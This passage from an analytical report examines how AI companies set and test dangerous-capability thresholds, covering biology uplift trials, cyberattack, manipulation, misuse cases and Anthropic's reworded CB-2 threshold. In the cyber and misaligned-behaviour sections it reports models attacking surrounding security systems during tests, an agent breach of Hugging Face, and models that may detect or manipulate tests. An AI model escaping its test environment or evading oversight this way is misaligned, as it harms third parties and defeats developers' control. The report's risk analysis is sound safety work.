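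Brent and McKelvey's historical example can't settle this. They chose a man who succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work that worries them, but he wasn't working with living organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks these make biology especially difficult because they react unpredictably to small changes in handling. The dialogues with the models show what a model can say, but not what a beginner could do with it, because the people asking were experts who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer.

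Scientists at SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, take a position between these two. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) object to lumping very different skills together. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, learning to adapt it to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly thinks that models can replace some know-how that used to take decades to acquire.

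If SecureBio is right about where the difficulty lies, its test covers the right skill, because many of the questions ask what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio's view is unsurprising given that it built the test, but researchers can check it. If it is correct, beginners should manage basic laboratory work without much trouble, and a model that gives good advice should help them with the rest.

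### Trials of written plans

RAND's 2023 planning exercise, published in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Its 45 participants planned a biological attack in 15 teams, some of which had a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials, reports that the model made no significant difference (p = 0.64). If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. But with 15 teams, even split as evenly as possible, RAND could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations.

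Anthropic's trials followed a similar course at first. In 2024 the company tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift. In the 2025 planning trial described earlier, biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric, and novices with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Those using the model also made substantially fewer mistakes that would have made their plans fail.

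Anthropic thinks its results differ from RAND's because models had improved greatly since 2023. That probably explains most of the difference, although the two trials also had different participants and marking. Anthropic admits that a written trial leaves out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

The marks are also hard to interpret, because a rubric adds up points for separate steps, while a real project fails if any essential step fails. A plan could therefore gain many marks and still have no better chance of working. Even with Opus 4, every plan contained at least one critical failure. Only the count of critical failures comes close to measuring whether a plan would work, and even that depends on experts correctly predicting what would have gone wrong.

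The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller planning trial in 2026 before releasing its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Twenty people had five hours to write a plan, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi, so the difference between the groups depended entirely on the three people who scored above zero. No group worked with the internet alone, so the trial can't measure uplift over the internet. It gives some evidence about whether Beam adds to what attackers can already get, but Reflection warns that the estimates are uncertain.

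### Trials in a laboratory

Two early pilots tested hands-on laboratory work instead of written answers. In one, in 2024, Anthropic had eight people try basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, because everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested, but the pilot was too small to offer more than that. If the two groups were the same size, the result could have been statistically significant only if everyone in one group had succeeded and everyone in the other had failed.

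*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the other pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine experiment, five with an AI reasoning model and five with only the internet. The group with the model tended to do better, but the trial was again far too small to show much.

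*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

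Active Site let a control group of 76 people use the internet but blocked AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before Active Site assigned them to a group. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

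Active Site decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who finished all three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main result) | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | P = 0.759 |
| Keeping cells alive and growing, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
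| Keeping cells alive and growing, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, estimated later from all the data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 78% chance that models help |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated later from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 86% chance that models help |

The main result does not show that models are useless in a laboratory. So few people finished the core tasks that the interval runs from a large drop in the completion rate to a large rise. At its upper end, models would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group to finish. With the rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The first section's example needed more than five times as many people per group to detect a rise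 from 5% to 10%.

The secondary results suggest that models helped somewhat. People with models finished the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But these results need some caution, because the researchers designed the statistical model behind the last two rows of the table after seeing how few people finished. The P values also come from one-sided tests of whether models help, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The favourable result for regular attenders excludes people who gave up or missed sessions.

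Progress through the early steps without more completed projects matches the four-stage example from the first section, where help at an easy stage hardly changed the chance of finishing. Hong and colleagues think the early progress may matter more than that example suggests, because people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually, and eight weeks may not have been long enough to see this.

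The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, partly funded the trial, and Anthropic co-sponsored it. The Forum had one representative on the trial's advisory board and no authority over the design. Active Site registered its main measure before the work began, which would have made it hard to pick a more convenient one afterwards.

### Hands or advice

The trial weakens the strongest version of the argument from skill. More than half of the control group completed the cell task using only the internet, though Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, so videos seem to convey at least some of the knowledge that written instructions leave out. This agrees with SecureBio's claim that basic skills are easy to pick up, and with what Anthropic saw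 in its pilot.

Something else must have stopped nearly everyone from finishing. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out what. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) looked at a core task in which participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

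The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempts and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 people who completed the task were 41% of those 29. They were only about 21% of the original 56, which had made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

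The 41% probably slightly overstates how well beginners would do with the right materials and method, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even among them, more than half failed. Still, 31 people failed because of choices they could have made on a computer, compared with 17 who failed afterwards. The models had often given incorrect advice, and the beginners did not catch the errors, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had warned. Better models can fix this weakness, though not a lack of practice.

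Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it is still based on the quality of written advice, and the last predictions of laboratory results made on that basis were wrong.

### Whether written scores predicted laboratory results

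OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial. The beginners in the trial's AI group could use o3 whenever they liked. Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) estimated that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both estimates were too high, especially the one for the AI group.

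Studies of uplift on written tasks also found much larger effects. In a 2026 study using models of the same generation, 57 novices answered biology problems about four times as accurately with a model as without. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for difficult virology work, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that procedures written by models have since proved workable in a laboratory, and that models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

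*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. One reason for caution is that the control group's success rate limits how high the ratio can go. On the cell task, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. It can be much higher on a test where the control group does very badly.

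That doesn't explain the whole gap. The control group's 6.6% on the core tasks left plenty of room for a fourfold increase, but the trial's interval excludes one. The models may have helped, as the written scores indicated, but the scores badly overstated how much. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write the questions. An expert knows the right terms and can judge the answer, while a beginner may ask a vague question and believe a wrong reply.

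The result also bears on Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model was in the trial, and people who could use it alongside its competitors were no more likely to finish. Anthropic's tests seem to have prompted the safeguards well before the model could do what the threshold describes. That doesn't make the precaution wrong, because the trial's interval reaches 2.62 and so would not have ruled out the danger either.

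### How trials can mislead

It is easier to succeed in a trial like Active Site's than outside it. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to acquire materials or set anything up. Some of the tasks were also simpler than in real work, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

The METR essay gives 15 percentage points as an example of a large uplift that a future trial might find. If only one real group in ten could get a similar laboratory, the same model would raise an average group's chance of completing this part of the work by 1.5 points. However, supplying the equipment can also hide uplift, because a model might have helped participants find it, but they had no reason to ask.

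In other ways the trial probably understated what a determined attacker could do. Participants had eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and earned an hourly wage with a bonus for completing the programme. An attacker might work for a year, bring in colleagues and care far more about the outcome. Many participants also used the models half-heartedly or poorly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. More practice with AI might have helped, although people who used the models more did no better on the cell task.

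According to the essay, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. The answer probably depends on what the trials are used to estimate. Even the control group's 6.6% is surely much too high as an estimate of the chance that a beginner could complete a whole weapons project. But the trial more likely underestimates how much a current model could help a committed person with laboratory work, mainly because the models it used are now more than a year old.

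### The wait for newer trials

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a finished hands-on trial with 2026 models. Reflection says that its laboratory trials, meant for more capable models than Beam, are at an early stage. Transformer reports that internal studies at the AI Security Institute have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. But a success rate shows little about how much the model helped without a control group's rate for comparison.

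The delay has much more to do with how long a trial takes than with what it costs. A team of four worked on Active Site's trial for more than a year, and companies released four frontier models while it was running. A company usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR essay, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A question set can be reused, but models often score too high on it within months for it to remain useful, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

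So if companies choose tests because they are easy, they seem to care more about speed than price. The essay proposes a trial about every six months, as Ho and Berg do, but only if the company can tighten its safeguards should the next trial bring bad news. A company that has published a model's weights can't do that. Even for other companies, six months in 2026 was long enough for models to change a great deal.

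### Obstacles that published tests do not reach

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separately measuring how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Published tests now cover most of these tasks to some extent, but very little of the rest of a weapons project.

| Obstacle | Closest published test | What it leaves out |
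|---|---|---|
| Finding information and planning | Question sets and planning trials | Whether the plan would work |
| Working out what went wrong | Virology Capabilities Test, BioBasicsBench | Whether a beginner would notice the problem and ask about it |
| Basic laboratory work | The trial by Hong and colleagues | Newer models and longer projects |
| Getting materials and a laboratory | Anthropic's planning trials | Actually getting them |
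| Joining the stages into one project | None | Everything |
| Working as a team for months or years | None | Everything |
| Production in quantity, and delivery | None | Everything |
| Keeping the project secret | None | Everything |

OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Its 100 routine tasks require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. This is closer to the judgement Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes when she says that experienced scientists can see whether their cells look "happy", although the model is still limited to what someone shows it.

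Some of the gaps in the table are probably deliberate. A realistic public test of delivery could help an attacker, and governments may have done work of this kind in secret. Other gaps exist because the tests would be very hard to run, such as one that compares teams of strangers, with and without a chatbot, as they spend two years learning to work together in hiding.

The gaps matter most if the untested obstacles are the ones that stop people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough indication of whether they are. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. They apparently expected other obstacles to keep much of that uplift from leading to outbreaks, though they may also have been counting outbreaks unrelated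 to novices using AI. Even so, a doubling is a large increase for a harm this severe, so they did not think laboratory success was irrelevant.

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, depends on whether a model can replace a leading specialist on a team. It is further from any published test than CB-1 is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no single person holds all the knowledge a weapons project needs. In Kazakhstan, the visiting experts filled the gaps in the factory's knowledge, which supports Anthropic's choice of specialist expertise as the bottleneck. But the staff still needed years of local experiments, so a model could match a leading specialist and still leave much of the team's problem unsolved.

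Active Site's trial can't show how large that remaining problem is, because its participants were beginners who worked alone. According to the METR essay, trials with expert teams are likely to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and dangerous research needs closer supervision.

Automation might also make laboratory skill less of a barrier, even if chatbots get no better at teaching it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, restocked it and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and the published demonstrations did not involve work on living cells. Turner says the demonstrations don't establish that a novice could do anything dangerous.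 But a person using such a laboratory needs less practical skill than Active Site's participants did, and a trial of how well a model teaches bench work would not detect the difference.

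## Which dangers have thresholds, and what misuse has been seen

Biological weapons are both extremely dangerous and heavily tested, so a threshold for them could reflect either severity or ease of testing. Other dangers separate the two explanations better. Testers can check fairly easily whether a model can break into a computer system or change someone's mind. They have much more trouble finding out whether a model would secretly work against its developer, or how far it could help with a nuclear weapon. If ease of testing decided coverage, companies would have thresholds for cyberattack and manipulation but none for nuclear and radiological weapons or for misaligned behaviour, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

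The table compares three companies' policies and the reasons behind them. Google DeepMind's entries for manipulation and misaligned behaviour date from 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold. The policy gives only a general reason: it covers the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most | Two thresholds. Models could tip the balance from defence to attack, or get past OpenAI's own controls | Threshold. Help with high-impact attacks could add severe expected harm |
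| Manipulation | No threshold. In 2025 the company said it did not understand the danger well enough | No threshold since 2025. The harms do not fit its definition of severe | Threshold. Models could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Misaligned behaviour | Threshold. Sabotage by a model could make a later catastrophe much more likely | No firm threshold. The threat models and tests need more research | Threshold, though exploratory. A model might undermine human control |
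| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold now. An earlier version had one, and the current policy does not explain the change | No threshold since 2025. Full study needs classified information, and physical barriers are high | Threshold, shared with biological and chemical weapons |

Three of the six entries for the easily tested dangers are thresholds, and so are three of the six for the hard-to-test ones. Ease of testing therefore predicts coverage poorly, although twelve entries are far too few for statistics. Google has a threshold for all four dangers, so its column isn't evidence for either answer. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattack and no firm one for either of the hard-to-test dangers, which mostly fits its rule that a danger must be measurable. Anthropic does nearly the opposite, with a threshold for misaligned behaviour and none for the two dangers that are easiest to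 test.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned behaviour covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. For now, the company applies this to models used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with how developers train and test later models. Part of the threshold concerns how people use a model, which no test of the model can measure. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The company therefore probably did not choose this threshold for ease of testing.

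OpenAI's tiers for this danger are still exploratory, but a danger can become easier to test after something goes wrong. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If labs wait for a good test before setting a threshold, they may not be able to set one until after an accident.

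Anthropic's removal of nuclear weapons from its threshold is harder to explain than OpenAI's, because only OpenAI's framework gives reasons. Anthropic's earlier threshold and a category in OpenAI's 2023 framework both covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies have since narrowed their thresholds to biology and chemistry. Google still groups all four. This doesn't show that Google can test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, because a company can use biological tests as the indicator for a whole category, as OpenAI does for chemistry.

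### Cyberattack

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack if it removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and the attacks that exploit them. A model meets the Critical threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

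OpenAI gives two reasons for the High threshold for cyberattack. Automation could greatly increase the volume of attacks that already happen, and a model that could hack and act alone for long periods might get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other danger. Because of the second risk, a model at High for cyberattack needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. The guidelines for a model at High for biology don't include that requirement.

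The tests behind these thresholds come much closer to the real danger than any test in biology, because testers can watch the model do a sample of what the threshold describes. Nobody could ethically arrange that for a biological weapon. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on those, the model found and used two more that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. It still takes some judgement to conclude from those two results that Astra could attack the "many" critical systems in the threshold.

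Cyber tests are easy to score but can be hard to contain, because a model that can attack real systems in a test can also attack the wrong ones. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is one example. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported sustained and potentially harmful activity when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided.

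### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy doesn't explain why cyberattacks in particular have no threshold. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and that other policies deal with other harms. Since it reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, it may believe that cyberattacks alone would rarely do that much damage, which would be a decision about severity. Difficulty of testing is a much less likely reason, because Anthropic tests hacking ability anyway. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no threshold for them.

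One objection is that the policy no longer matches the company's concerns. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that cyberattack has no chapter or formal rating in Anthropic's report, yet drives more of the report's changes than any other subject. It affected the rating for misaligned behaviour, the monitoring of models, the security of model weights and the decision about how long to keep users' data. Anthropic could reply that a model that hacks on its own initiative belongs under misaligned behaviour, but that category doesn't cover a criminal who asks an obedient model for help.

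Anthropic has also restricted models because of their hacking ability, though no threshold required it. It gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

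Anthropic released its next model, Claude Fable, to the public two months later, and officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions. A threshold in Anthropic's policy would have given both sides a published description of the danger and the safeguards it required, though it would not have bound the government.

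Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave defenders a head start with Astra, but it did so under a formal threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on September 3, two days after announcing the Critical designation. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more people working on defence. The main practical difference is that outsiders can compare OpenAI's decision with a published description of Critical, while Anthropic's policy has no comparable description for cyberattack.

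### Clearer warnings than in biology

SecureBio thinks the warning signs before Mythos were relatively clear. Security experts had said for years that models were passing the milestones that would make them useful in real operations. The experts could not tell exactly when a model would become dangerous, but they had a fair idea of what a dangerous model would be able to do.

SecureBio expects biology to be harder because the model can't do the whole job. In a cyberattack, a model can find a flaw, then write and run the code to exploit it, all on computers. In biology, somebody has to obtain materials and do physical work, and the model may help with only some of this. SecureBio therefore expects danger to increase gradually with uplift, with no single clear threshold. Governments could be surprised by when a dangerous ability appears and disagree about whether it counts as dangerous.

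This explains well why a threshold is easier to write for cyberattack. It also makes Anthropic's choice harder to explain by measurability, because the company wrote two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, where the line is blurred, and none for cyberattack, where it is clearer. Apart from how easy the dangers are to observe, the main difference SecureBio describes is that biological threats can copy themselves and favour the attacker, which are both reasons to expect greater harm.

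SecureBio's own evidence about biology has a weakness found throughout this field. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks into one score, which has risen across generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because they refuse more questions, so a lower score can reflect better safeguards with no loss of ability. The index also doesn't show how much more a beginner could do in a laboratory when scores rise. SecureBio builds such tests and recommends more of them, although that doesn't make its comparison wrong.

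### Manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, having tracked it since 2023. But that September, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm.

Measurability could explain part of this, because Google said the new threshold built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it. The definition of severe harm probably explains more. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election might not cause any of them. Google's wording doesn't limit severe harm to those kinds. OpenAI also said that many persuasion problems need solutions across society, such as standards that show where content came from.

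In its document for regulators, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of finding an approach to harm from manipulation.

Persuasion is much easier to test than harmful manipulation. A researcher can measure whether one conversation changed one person's mind, but not what millions of conversations would do to a country. If manipulation is therefore counted as hard to test, cyberattack is the only easily tested danger left in the table. Two of its three entries are thresholds, compared with four of the nine for the other dangers. This count is slightly better for the sceptics, but cyberattack would no longer have the higher share if either OpenAI or Google had no cyber threshold.

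People are already misusing models this way. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Russian state media used Claude to write propaganda that posed as independent journalism. No single piece of such propaganda is a catastrophe, and the same problem arises with cyberattacks.

### The attacks of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a suspected Russian espionage group, criminals, and a lone political activist who used stolen access to a model.

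In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. Since then, the approach has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and anyone can now download tools that reproduce much of it. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks.

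The espionage group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all the work. In another case, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

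These numbers don't measure uplift very well. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to each attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group of the same attackers working without AI. Its investigators have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The cases are also a poor guide to typical misuse, because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones it found.

The cases are more useful for judging what a cyber test should cover. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is that AI speeds up every part of an operation and lets attackers reach more targets with fewer people. It thinks many commentators focus too much on AI finding and exploiting flaws on a large scale. OpenAI's published evidence about Astra's abilities mostly covered finding and exploiting flaws, the parts a computer can score most easily because an attack either works or doesn't. The sceptics therefore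 have a point even in the field with the best tests. Whether the policies cover cyberattack doesn't seem to depend on how easy it is to measure, but the choice of what to test within it may.

Only one of the malicious operations, an attempt to copy a model's abilities without permission, used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The rest used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic attributes this to the safeguards on the stronger models, which may be right, but attackers also had more time with the older ones. People did this damage with models well below the most capable available, so a threshold that applies only when a new model reaches a new level of ability would not have prevented it.

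### Harm that adds up

Anthropic's account of these attacks fits OpenAI's High threshold fairly well, because that threshold covers the scaling up of existing attacks. It fits the Critical threshold less well, since the attackers relied largely on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen credentials. OpenAI wrote the High threshold in April 2025, before any of these operations became public, so it had at least anticipated this kind of harm.

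Definitions of severe harm can miss damage spread across many small incidents. The $1 billion mark in OpenAI's document for regulators applies to a single incident. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year, each costing its victims $2 million, and AI lets them carry out 5,000. The yearly damage rises by $8 billion, from $2 billion to $10 billion, but no single attack comes near $1 billion. A model that added a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster would add less damage on average, $5 billion a year, but that disaster would fit the definition.

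The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't say that the harm must come from a single incident, so many small losses could in principle add up to the hundreds of billions of dollars it specifies. But it also requires the harm to be felt at once or to have no feasible remedy. A gradual rise in ordinary attacks would probably fail this condition because it gives defenders time to respond.

A reasonable argument for leaving such harm out is that victims can recover from many small losses, and companies can improve their security as losses mount. Neither may be possible after an attack that disables a country's power supply for months. OpenAI also says its other safety measures cover many harms below its definition of severe, and Anthropic says it deals with less severe harm through its rules for users.

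The argument works only if defenders keep up with attackers. In Anthropic's account, the espionage group's AI agents noticed when security products had detected the group's tools and rebuilt them automatically. Detecting an attacker's tools used to give defenders time, but it may now give them very little. A limit on expected harm, as in the third view, would count frequent small attacks and rare disasters together. A company with capability thresholds has to notice separately when small attacks have become too frequent, and none of the three policies in the table sets a number for that.

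### Five cases of biological research

The same Anthropic publication describes five cases from those months in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the users were researchers and that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response. One group had ties to a military research institute, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Another user had state funding, and another worked in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

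Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are behind significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that these actors routinely evade its access controls. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's view that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

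Outside experts disagreed about what the users were doing. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's account before publication, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the account whether the research was connected to a weapons programme.

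Koblentz noted that armed forces also pay for research on infectious diseases to protect their troops. To judge a case, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. He accepted that hiding one's identity from Anthropic could be a sign of secrecy, but it could also mean that a scientist in a blocked country wanted the best available tool for ordinary work.

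Koblentz's reading seems safer, because Anthropic did not publish most of the information he lists. A separate 30-day search found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what the company calls "adversarial state institutions", and Anthropic judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science. Weber may know more than he could say publicly, but the published evidence shows only who is asking for this kind of help and doesn't establish what they intend to do with it.

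### Thresholds written for novices

The five cases involved working scientists, while the companies' lower biological thresholds, Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High, concern people with a basic technical background. The higher thresholds cover skilled people, but only if the model does something extraordinary, such as replacing a world-leading specialist or enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous novel threat. A model could save a competent scientist months of work on a known danger without reaching either higher threshold.

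This gap is explicit in OpenAI's document for regulators. Its lowest tier for weapons includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", and the next tier is about novices. So a model that made it considerably easier for experts to create known threats, but was still too difficult for novices to use well, could apparently stay in the lowest tier.

The four-stage example from the first section shows why this could matter. The novice had a 5% chance of passing the hardest stage. Suppose a trained scientist has a 50% chance at that stage and the same chances as the novice at the other three. Without a model, the scientist's overall chance of success is 18% and the novice's is 1.8%. If a model makes success certain at every stage except the hardest, those chances rise to 50% and 5%. Both grow by the same proportion, but the scientist's rises by 32 percentage points and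 the novice's by only 3.2.

This kind of help would produce more additional successes among novices than among scientists only if more than ten novices tried for every scientist who did. That is possible, because people with a science degree far outnumber specialists. Companies worry about novices for this reason, and many experts agree. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security specialists who saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states. But nobody has published a good estimate of how many people in either group would try.

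Five cases can't supply that estimate. A scientist who works on a project with Claude for weeks leaves more evidence for investigators than a beginner who asks a few alarming questions and gives up when the model refuses. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so a beginner's attempt might not have been included. The lack of beginners among the five is therefore weak evidence that beginners aren't trying.

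The novice thresholds may also indirectly protect against misuse by scientists, because safeguards that block dangerous biological answers can stop experts as well as novices. But the companies decide how strong those safeguards must be, and which subjects they cover, by considering what a novice could do with the answers. An expert can use a partial answer that would be useless to a novice, including one that looks like ordinary research.

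Judging by the 35 research efforts, blocking more of those answers would interfere with a great deal of legitimate science. Anthropic concluded that it would need evidence about users' accounts and institutions to decide who should get access. SecureBio similarly wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. Verification would probably work well against novices, who have no institution to vouch for them, but it would work less well against a state-funded scientist with a real laboratory and a plausible project. Someone turned away by one company can also try another. In the case linked to the military institute, after Claude refused, the group took its request to a different model with weaker safeguards.

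## What companies decide when tests stop giving answers

CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, is meant to cover skilled teams, but the company has little to measure it with. Nobody can ethically test whether a model would let such a team make a new weapon. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had a different problem in 2026, because models became too capable for the tasks the company had used to show they were below it. Anthropic still had to decide in both cases, and it reworded both thresholds during the year.

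### CB-2 before and after May

Until May 26, 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" people who have some expertise and money make novel weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company saw the danger before the change.

| | February 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
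| Who gets help | Moderately resourced actors, such as teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much help | Significant help | Enough to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| How severe the outcome | Damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

The changes to CB-2 allow for a less extreme outcome, since a weapon no worse than COVID-19 now counts, but they require the model to give much more help. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of making a sufficiently destructive weapon on its own, 4% with a model, and 10% with a leading specialist instead. The model has quadrupled the team's chances, which most people would call significant help, but it hasn't replaced the specialist. It could have met the CB-2 threshold in April but not in June.

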